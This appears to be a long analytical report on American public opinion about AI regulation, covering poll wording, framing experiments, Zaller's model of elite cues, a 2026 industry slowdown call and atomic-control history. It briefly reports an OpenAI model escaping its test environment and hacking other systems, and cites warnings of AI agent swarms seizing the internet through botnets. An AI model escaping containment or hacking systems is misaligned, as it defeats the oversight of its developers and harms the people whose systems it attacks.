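The question that produced the 78 to 8 result in the AI Policy Institute's survey gave no argument against regulation. Its guardrails option mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, but no drawbacks. Its no-regulation option offered no benefit, such as cheaper products, new medicines or a lead over China. The Institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", which is true of many other questions in the survey.

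When the institute did quote critics, support was usually lower. After reading that a bill requiring safety tests before release might slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71 percent supported it and 13 percent opposed it. For government testing focused on national security, 59 percent were in favor and 23 percent were opposed. These questions were about somewhat different policies, so the criticism may not account for the whole difference. Still, supporters of oversight outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in all eight versions the institute compared.

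### What happens when people hear both sides

Researchers at the University of Maryland use a much longer format called a "public consultation survey", in which people read a briefing and judge arguments for and against a proposal before voting on it. Experts from each side of the debate review the material beforehand. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on one such survey of 1,202 adults, held between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

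One proposal would require AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and medical coverage. Respondents read five arguments for it and five against, in turn. Supporters argued, for example, that the government should prevent harm instead of reacting to it, and that a program meant to detect benefit fraud had wrongly accused thousands of people. Opponents argued that caution would slow innovation, that companies would fix problems out of self-interest, and that officials could build their own biases into the tests.

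Between 77 and 84 percent of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59 and 69 percent found each opposing argument convincing. For the first pair of arguments, the figures were 83 and 60 percent, so at least 43 percent of respondents must have found both convincing. In the final vote, 79 percent favoured the proposal and 20 percent opposed it.

Some of that support was lukewarm. Just before the vote, people rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and 70 percent gave it more than 5. At least 9 percent of the sample therefore voted for a proposal they considered tolerable at best. Independents were the least enthusiastic group, with 63 percent in favour. They had also heard the least about the subject. Half of them knew little or nothing about concerns over AI, compared with about a third of the whole sample, according to the full questionnaire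 in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

This is better evidence than a one-line question, but it has weaknesses. A supporting argument came first in every pair. Supporters could describe real victims, while the opponents' arguments were mostly abstract. Because everyone read the arguments, there was no comparison group to show how people would have voted without them.

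The Program for Public Consultation had also asked about these proposals in March 2024, and support had barely changed since then. It went from 81 to 79 percent for testing and from 77 to 78 percent for government audits, so the totals probably didn't depend on a particular week's news. Individual opinions may still have been unstable, since many of Converse's respondents changed sides while the totals stayed much the same.

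Support fell further for the one international proposal, a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control, with an agency to enforce it. In 2024, 81 percent of Americans favoured US efforts to create such a treaty, and 74 percent did in 2025. Support was this high even though respondents first read arguments against the treaty and majorities found them convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain an advantage by using the weapons anyway. But the public would give up much less under a ban on one kind of weapon than under a limit on AI in general.

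### The rival polls on California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans to prevent mass casualties or damage. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Supporters and opponents both commissioned polls, much as rival groups had done over the SALT II arms treaty in the 1970s.

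The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, surveyed over 1,000 people in August. It told them that a new state agency would "determine how AI models can be developed", that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave California and take jobs with them. It gave them no argument for the bill. Twenty-eight percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The Chamber promoted the result before it published the question, which the journalist Garrison Lovely obtained for The American Prospect.

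The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a "push poll", a question designed to push people towards an answer. The Chamber replied that it had taken the language from the bill. But a small startup was very unlikely to spend $100 million training a model, so the question was misleading about who would pay.

Polls by the bill's supporters, by contrast, found majorities in favour. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, found 77 percent support in May. The AI Policy Institute found 59 percent in July. Its early August poll, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, reported 65 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Later that month it found 70 percent support when its question described a law requiring safety tests and making developers liable if they caused "catastrophic harm" without taking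 "appropriate precautions", a phrase few people would object to.

In September the institute wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill. Their first question listed the bill's requirements, including audits and a new state board. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, and the supporters' argument that future models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Of 1,018 likely voters, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. This was close to the result of the institute's own poll in early August and very far from the Chamber's.

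Supporters of the bill had a smaller lead in the rest of the joint poll. When the AI Policy Institute listed more objections and asked which side's arguments people agreed with more, supporters led by 54 to 28 percent. When another question named prominent people on each side and mentioned the harm to startups, they led by 48 to 33. Some of the drop from the first question's 37-point lead could be due to the names, or to asking which side people agreed with instead of whether they supported the bill. But probably few voters had ever thought about the first question's objection, which was about open-source AI, and opponents in a real campaign would have chosen a stronger one.

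Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), about two weeks after voters answered the joint poll.

### Experiments with framing

Polls are hard to compare because their samples, dates and the policies they ask about differ as well as their wording. An experiment avoids this problem by showing randomly assigned groups different messages and then asking them all the same questions.

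Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early survey experiment on AI and China in 2019. They told every respondent that leading analysts believed a US–China arms race in AI was beginning. Some people then went straight to the questions, and the others first read one of three short news articles. In one, a senior national security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

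Everyone then rated how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and the second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

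The warning about war lowered support for investment without clearly raising support for working with China, and the same warning attributed to Hawking did neither. This is weak evidence that such a warning makes people want cooperation. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, so one could have stood out by chance. The speakers also changed along with the messages. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a way around that last problem, which is to remove the names from quotations before people judge them.

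Many people didn't see a conflict between the two policies. Across the whole sample, whichever article people had read, if any, answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 (a perfect conflict would give −1). A pollster who asked the same public about only one policy could report support for an arms race or for cooperation, depending on which policy they chose.

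Extinction warnings have had larger and better-tested effects. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each person read five news headlines with opening lines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

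The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such headlines made people care less about present harms, as some critics of extinction warnings believe. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Respondents in every group still thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

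This is good evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individual readers from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the warnings could still draw the attention of regulators and funders away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in one of their experiments, but their main results are about concern, and a person can become more worried without wanting a new law.

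Framing can change support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative US sample of 2,142 people positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising it, even though environmental effects have little to do with most AI safety rules.

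*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about the dangers of AI Americans find most compelling. In October 2025, 1,063 respondents compared 18 messages on six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include members of a group that campaigns on AI risk, conclude that extinction is the wrong theme for reaching the public.

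Their result is consistent with the headline experiments because it ranks messages against one another, so extinction would come last even if all 18 messages changed people's minds. It also measures what people found compelling rather than what they did. In the same project's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to those jobs with politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could drag down the theme's average, as happened with mental health.

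A possible compromise is to change the order in which a message presents the risks. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The story that worked in all the groups began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then to catastrophe. Groups this small can help a campaign write a speech, but they can't show how many voters it would persuade.

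### How long the effects last

Experiments of this kind usually measure opinion minutes after people have read the message, when the effect is likely to be strongest. None of the experiments described above shows whether the effect lasted a month.

The closest evidence is about persuasion by chatbots on other political subjects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which a chatbot openly argued against the views of 1,406 people. A single conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 64th percentile. In the field experiment, chatbots tried to persuade people covertly over eight weeks of ordinary use, and views hardly changed. Besides the difference in length, people in a survey have to pay attention to the subject, while ordinary users can talk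 about something else. This is a reason to expect real campaigns to have smaller effects than survey experiments, even without accounting for forgetting.

The effects of some messages may last longer. Zhang and Dafoe recommended testing newspaper opinion articles, citing a 2018 study by Alexander Coppock and others, *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. Campaigns can also repeat their messages, which a one-off experiment cannot imitate. But opponents will also be repeating theirs, and the joint poll on SB 1047 suggests that this would shrink supporters' lead.

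### Is support for regulation only a product of wording?

In *Polling as Propaganda* (March 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, attacked a survey by Blue Rose Research, which had tested messages for Democrats. One question asked people to choose between helping American workers and giving incentives to technology companies that might profit "while eliminating jobs". ITIF objected that this was a false choice because new technology can raise living standards for workers too. The survey also measured reactions to an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF said had no credible basis.

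These criticisms are fair, but another is weaker. ITIF said it was circular to tell people that the economy was "rigged for the elite" and then report as a finding that 64 percent agreed. But respondents had an alternative. In the results published by Blue Rose Research (2026), 64 percent chose that view and 26 percent chose the statement that things in America are "mostly fair for everyone". ITIF also accepted that public anxiety about AI is real. It criticized one partisan survey, which is far from enough to show that pollsters manufactured the demand for regulation.

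Results from other sponsors make that hard to believe. Regulation won in polls by Quinnipiac and Annenberg, which were not tied to a campaign, and among people who had read five arguments against it. In a Gallup poll, only 9 percent of adults wanted the government to develop AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety and data security rules, and 11 percent were unsure. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80 percent chose mandatory standards when offered four approaches, from a pause to free development. The Chamber of Commerce got a result against regulation, but only by asking a misleading question with no opposing argument, and even that result was 46 percent, short of a majority.

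Most Americans clearly support safety rules for AI, but the size of that majority is much less certain. A sponsor can get almost any figure from about 55 to 85 percent by choosing the wording, so a five-point rise between two different polls is meaningless.

The reply also holds only for policies that pollsters have tested in many ways. Support for a ban ranged from 21 to 63 percent in a single survey. Polls also differ on whether people would accept falling behind China for the sake of safety. A majority of voters would accept it in exchange for stricter rules, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), but Politico's respondents were split over whether a slowdown was worth it.

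Surveys have tested opinion on international rules far less. The seven-country conjoint experiment found only a slight preference for them overall and none in the United States. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 55 percent supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26 percent opposed it. That was the lowest support for any proposal the survey presented with arguments on both sides. Among Republicans, 49 percent were in favour and 33 percent against. In the question, supporters spoke of "coordinating with allies", while opponents warned that China would carry on "without restrictions". Voters therefore judged an agreement that left China out, not one that bound both China and the United States.

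## How leaders' and experts' statements move opinion

People rarely see a balanced description of an AI policy outside a survey. They hear about it from a politician, a company head or a friend, and the speaker can matter as much as the message. John Zaller's account of this process, the best known, explains why the same kind of statement sometimes moves nearly everyone in one direction and sometimes divides them by party.

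### Receive, accept, sample

In the first step of Zaller's three-step model, people receive a message, meaning they come across it and understand it. People who follow politics closely do this more often. In the second step, they accept or reject the message. According to the teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. For example, a conservative who has never heard which side conservatives are on has no reason to object.

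In the third step, people answer a pollster with whatever thoughts come to mind. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that these include too many of the ideas that the questionnaire or recent events have just brought up. Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of student notes on Zaller's 1992 book, gives the chance that someone will support a policy as the fraction of their thoughts that favour it, so a person with three thoughts in favour and one against will support it about three times in four. A leader can therefore change poll results without converting anybody, by giving people a new thought or bringing an existing one to mind.

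The first two steps multiply:

*chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received*

Suppose a Democratic senator gives a speech calling for an AI treaty. The invented numbers below are for Republican voters who have no view on the treaty yet. In the first row, the speech gets ordinary news coverage. In the second, it gets heavy coverage for weeks. In the third, coverage is ordinary, but Republican leaders also call for the treaty.

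| Situation | Low attention | Middling attention | High attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats only, ordinary coverage | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |
| Democrats only, heavy coverage | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% | 1.0 × 0.1 = 10% |
| Both parties, ordinary coverage | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |

In the first row, moderately attentive Republicans change their opinions most. The least attentive would probably go along with the senator, but few of them hear her. The most attentive hear her but know that she is on the other side. Heavy coverage mainly changes the opinions of inattentive people. When both parties agree, the most attentive people lose their reason to resist and become the easiest to persuade.

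The same arithmetic explains how opinion divides when leaders disagree. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing messages. If Republican leaders campaign against the treaty, an attentive Republican has a 9 percent chance of accepting the Democratic message and, with the numbers in the third row, a 72 percent chance of accepting her own party's. Attentive Democrats are more likely to accept the Democratic message. People who pay little attention hardly hear either side, so the gap between the parties should open first among the best informed.

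### How well the model fits

Zaller's main case is the Vietnam War. In 1964 the US Senate authorised force by 88 votes to 2, and with so little dissent among leaders, the pro-war message reached the public almost unopposed. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller's explanation is that there was still little anti-war messaging, and only the most attentive liberals picked it up. If liberals had been thinking the war through for themselves, both groups should have moved in the same direction.

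A later example is the federal budget deficit. In 2007, under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it a very important problem, but in 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to do so. The switch was largest among the best informed.

The model did less well in Canada. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) used interviews with about 80 voters on each of the 47 days of the 1988 election campaign, which was about a free-trade agreement with the United States. Politically aware voters were more likely to receive the parties' messages. Sixty-five percent of the most aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. But among people who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion to their party or outlook. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest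 that in a fierce campaign anyone who hears the parties can make that connection. They also point out that the model's predictions depend on how intense and familiar a message is, which a defender of the model can decide after seeing the results.

Across 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found that people moved slightly toward the message's position whatever their ideology, and in most cases the change lasted at least ten days. This suggests that outright resistance is weaker than the 10 percent acceptance in the table implies. Supporters of different parties could still drift apart if they mostly hear different messages.

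Historical cases also exaggerate leaders' influence, because they include only the positions that leaders chose to take. In September 2002 a Gallup poll found 79 percent of Americans in favour of invading Iraq if other countries took part and 38 percent if the United States went alone. Yet many Democrats in Congress who disliked President Bush's request to authorise unilateral action voted for it, because they expected voters to punish them for weakness. Politicians usually don't give a cue they think will fail, and Zaller accepts that studies of the cues actually given will therefore overstate what leaders can do. Such studies would miss a president who privately favours a halt on superintelligence but says nothing because of the votes it would probably lose.

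### Experiments on who can change minds

Experiments avoid that problem because the researcher decides who says what. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine on international issues, including the rise of China, climate change and the use of force. Each gave people a view widely held among experts and varied whether it came from experts with no party label, Republican experts or Democratic experts.

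Where the parties' supporters were not far apart and many people did not yet share the expert view, every version of the message moved people toward that view, even one from the opposing party's experts. On issues that already divided the parties, experts without a party label had little effect, and messages with a party label widened the division. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Guisinger and Saunders cite an experiment in which an endorsement by Nobel Prize-winning economists raised support for trade. They also cite one on a hypothetical war in South Korea, in which party cues changed opinion but information about casualties did not.

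Foreign organisations can also give cues. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2018 experiment in which both ordinary Americans and foreign-policy professionals were more willing to send troops to repel an invasion when NATO backed the mission than when NATO opposed it. The effect was about the same size in both groups. Endorsements from allied governments might raise support for an AI treaty in a similar way, though a new AI agency would lack NATO's name recognition.

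People also take cues from one another. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, report five experiments in which cues from social peers were at least as strong as cues from political elites. They argue that people may lack information about foreign affairs but do have principles, and that they can get information from peers as well as elites. For a campaign on AI, this means that coworkers, relatives and friends can spread a scientist's warning to people who never saw it, but can also keep it from spreading if they find it silly.

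There is little evidence on AI itself. Zhang and Dafoe's comparison of Musk with Hawking cannot isolate the effect of the speaker, because the messages differed too. The Institute for Family Studies asked voters about quotations from five public figures. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against the working man. Voters agreed least with the quotation from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. But the Pope's sentence was also the easiest to agree with, so the survey ranks the statements and is weak evidence of the speakers' influence.

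*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much an expert can change opinions in person. It surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who already knew the subject well moved less, which is roughly what Zaller would predict if they arrived with more thoughts of their own. The study had no comparison group, and the typical respondent already put the risk at 50 percent before the event, so the results are not a good reason to expect the same shift among the general public.

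### Officials misjudge the public

The public also influences what leaders say, since officials choose their statements partly by guessing what voters will accept. Their guesses about public opinion on foreign policy are poor. Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 foreign-policy professionals, from government, Congress, universities, the press and interest groups, with surveys of 13,687 members of the public. When the professionals estimated what share of Americans held various views, their average estimate was wrong on 23 of the 24 questions. Across the questions, their estimates were almost uncorrelated with the true figures (r = 0.06).

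On average, 78 percent of the professionals underestimated support for policies of engagement with the world, such as joining international agreements, and 93 percent overestimated support for isolationist policies. Even professionals who favoured engagement thought the public opposed it, whereas studies of domestic politics find that officials often assume voters agree with them. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the error to an old stereotype of Americans as isolationists. In the NATO experiment, the professionals also underestimated how much the alliance's endorsement would influence the public.

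None of the 24 questions concerned AI. If the stereotype extends to AI, an official who favors an AI agreement could drop it because they wrongly expect a backlash. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, after all, showed no preference for national rules over international ones.

### The slowdown call of 12 September 2026

Researchers had issued open letters about AI for years. On 12 September 2026, the heads of the companies building the technology issued a warning too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

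Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, and asked the other leading firms to do likewise. He wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and then approach authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three possible agreements with rival states, in order of difficulty:

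- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves

Amodei compared the last of these to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

Three rivals backed Dario Amodei within days, though they had different measures in mind. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. He added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but that summer he had doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release, and had proposed that competitors test each other's models. Demis Hassabis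 of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers and probably funded by industry. Anthropic's head of policy asked for a national law with the power to block unsafe models and for an end to sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Industry leaders disagreed about slowing AI development, but a voter who read only the headlines would have thought that the people building AI wanted it to slow down. There were four proposals, and Huamani (2026) collected the objections in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already had the responsibility, the incentive and the legal liability to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, said market forces were enough and "we don't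 need any new laws". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of firms to control it. President Trump also objected, and his administration mainly argued that China would not slow down.

Others suspected the firms of serving themselves. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that AI executives have found a new strategy in talking up the danger of their product, whereas tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the danger of theirs.

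The usual reply is that the warnings came before the commercial advantage. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay published well over a year before the call, notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already said AI could lead to human extinction. In June 2026, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. Some of the promises also cost money. Altman said that safety measures carried "significant costs", and OpenAI put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work.

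This reply shows that the executives had these fears before September, but the remedies they propose could still be self-interested. Large firms can afford mandatory testing more easily than small ones, and a ban on chip sales to China would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But volunteering to let outsiders move freely around the office would be strange if the only aim were market share. The executives' motives are probably mixed, and Zuckerberg's and Huang's opposition suggests that they differ between firms.

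### Polls before and after the call

A poll that asked the same question shortly before and after the call would be best for judging its effect, and Navigator Research's polls come fairly close. In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025. Navigator also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 percent in December to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October.

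In the second series, the share rose four points in the eight months to August and ten in the next two. Views on regulation changed much less, and Quinnipiac found hardly any change in the share of people expecting AI to do harm in daily life. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put support for regulation among likely voters at 64 percent in the week after the call, against 61 percent in March, a difference within the margin of error. If the events of September affected opinion, they seem to have made people who already wanted regulation think it more urgent. In Zaller's terms this is the third step, in which an idea comes to mind more readily.

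But these polls cannot show that Amodei and his colleagues caused even that. An Anthropic researcher had resigned days earlier, publicly warning of catastrophe, Congress was angry about the hacking by OpenAI's models, and a midterm campaign was under way. Some of the rise to 16 percent may also have come before the essay. The two readings on regulation were ten months apart, so many other causes are possible.

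Support for AI development was also falling long before September. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024) describes an automated survey that has asked 11 new Americans every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, support averaged 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the 30 days to 31 May 2026. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and has since fallen by roughly one point a year. If views on regulation were following a similar trend, Navigator would have found an increase in October even if Amodei had said nothing.

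A daily series like this could reveal a sudden shift in mid-September, but with only 11 people a day, a small shift would take weeks to show up. The series also couldn't separate the effect of the essay from that of the resignation. Only an experiment could do that, by showing the essay to a random half of a sample of people who had not already heard the news.

### Is AI becoming a party issue?

In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The parties differed widely, however, in their trust in the United States to regulate it. Jones found that Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after the Republican Party won the presidency and both houses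 of Congress. He suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own side is in charge. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, as the partisan gap over the deficit did.

Democrats led on AI in polls from September 2026. Rasmussen called their advantage "significant", while the lead was large in Quinnipiac's poll and small in AP-NORC's, which let people answer that they trusted neither party. Some of this advantage probably has little to do with AI, since Rasmussen also found Democrats ahead on national security that month. Voters may have liked the party better in general.

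The parties are closer on regulation itself. Navigator's October survey found that majorities of Democrats (74 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) wanted more of it. If Republicans were taking their cue from Trump, they should not support it more than independents do. In a September poll reported by Gold, voters of both parties said the public and not Silicon Valley billionaires should decide the future of AI. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* notes that when the Annenberg survey compared Harris with Trump, the parties were about ten points closer on AI regulation than on immigration or inflation.

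This may be partly because party leaders were slow to take sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized* found broad support for AI policy among legislators of both parties in the issue's early years, when there were no established party cues or settled coalitions. It predicts that division will start if the parties come to define the problem differently or prefer different policy tools. There are signs of a split over policy tools. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which party preference already predicted whether people wanted to restrain the technology or help workers adapt to it.

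Republican voters currently hear conflicting messages from their own party's politicians. Trump opposes regulation, while Hawley attacks the industry and Obernolte has co-written a bill to audit it. Zaller's model would not predict that Republicans will unite behind one position while their leaders disagree. If Congress split along party lines in a close vote, even fairly inattentive voters would learn which position their party supports.

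## How officials shaped opinion on the atomic bomb, 1945–1949

The American officials who handled the atomic bomb after 1945 could influence the public by keeping secrets as well as by speaking. Experiments on elite cues test only the effect of what leaders say. The officials decided how much the public learned about how the bomb worked, how many the country had, and how soon the Soviet Union might build one. Several of them used this power during the first attempt at international control of atomic energy, which ran from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 to the first Soviet test four years later. Their efforts affected what the United States proposed and which side Americans blamed when the talks failed, but a more cooperative public would probably not have saved the talks.

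### From Hiroshima to the Baruch Plan

Before Hiroshima, the public had no opinion on the bomb because almost nobody knew about it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling it. Bohr left thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt had mainly begun to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

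The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Within a week, 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities, according to a poll reprinted in Gallup (2005). On 12 August the government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the science behind the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, supported the report's release, partly because it would define what people could safely say in public. He thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies.

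On 3 October 1945 President Harry Truman told Congress that he would seek international talks, starting with Britain and Canada. The Soviet Union joined the effort in December, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to negotiate (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress).

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with consultants led by David Lilienthal, drafted an American plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had headed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, wrote much of it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so it proposed that a UN authority own the mines and plants a state would need to make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would gain them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand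 over its facilities in stages and its bombs last. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. The plan also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that it could be used in a power station but not in a bomb, but denaturing turned out to be impractical.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress liked, to present the American position. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and changed it. His version, the Baruch Plan, left most mining and refining to private companies. It promised violators swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, which the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable, so the Americans could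 have collected the information and then withdrawn.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, opening with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. States would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. The talks continued without result until November 1949.

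### How far leaders followed the public

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that elite opinion mattered most throughout. A few officials made the decisions, and a plan they disliked had little chance of being adopted. But these officials also worried about the public and tried to win it over. In late 1945, domestic pressure led Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get concessions from Moscow in return. In 1948, a government policy paper on atomic warfare avoided the question of whether the United States would use the bomb first, so as not to upset the public.

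*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a doctoral thesis that draws on more than 500 opinion surveys, gives the public a larger role. Most of Truman's cabinet opposed international control, and Graham counts five earlier attempts to get the government to take it up, all of which failed while few people knew about the bomb. He concludes that public opinion, together with pressure from the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, led the government to take it up after Hiroshima. The State Department was commissioning confidential polls, and Byrnes once ordered a national survey that was completed within 24 hours.

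The dates don't support this conclusion very well. Graham says at least 70 percent of the public favoured negotiations, but the polls he cites are from December 1945 and March 1946, after Truman had announced the talks in October 1945. Byrnes's overnight poll also dates from December. It may have strengthened his growing support for control, but Zaidi and Dafoe say he changed his mind because he had found that having the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets.

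There is better evidence that public opinion limited what Truman would consider. When the cabinet discussed international control in September 1945, members had polls showing that the public opposed sharing the "secret" of the bomb. Stimson, the secretary of war, had proposed approaching Moscow, and opponents wrongly told the press that supporters of the idea wanted to give the secret away. Truman corrected the story and wrote in his memoirs that handing over the bomb had never been up for discussion. From then on, supporters of international control had to keep explaining that they did not want to give the bomb away.

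### Baruch's campaign for public support

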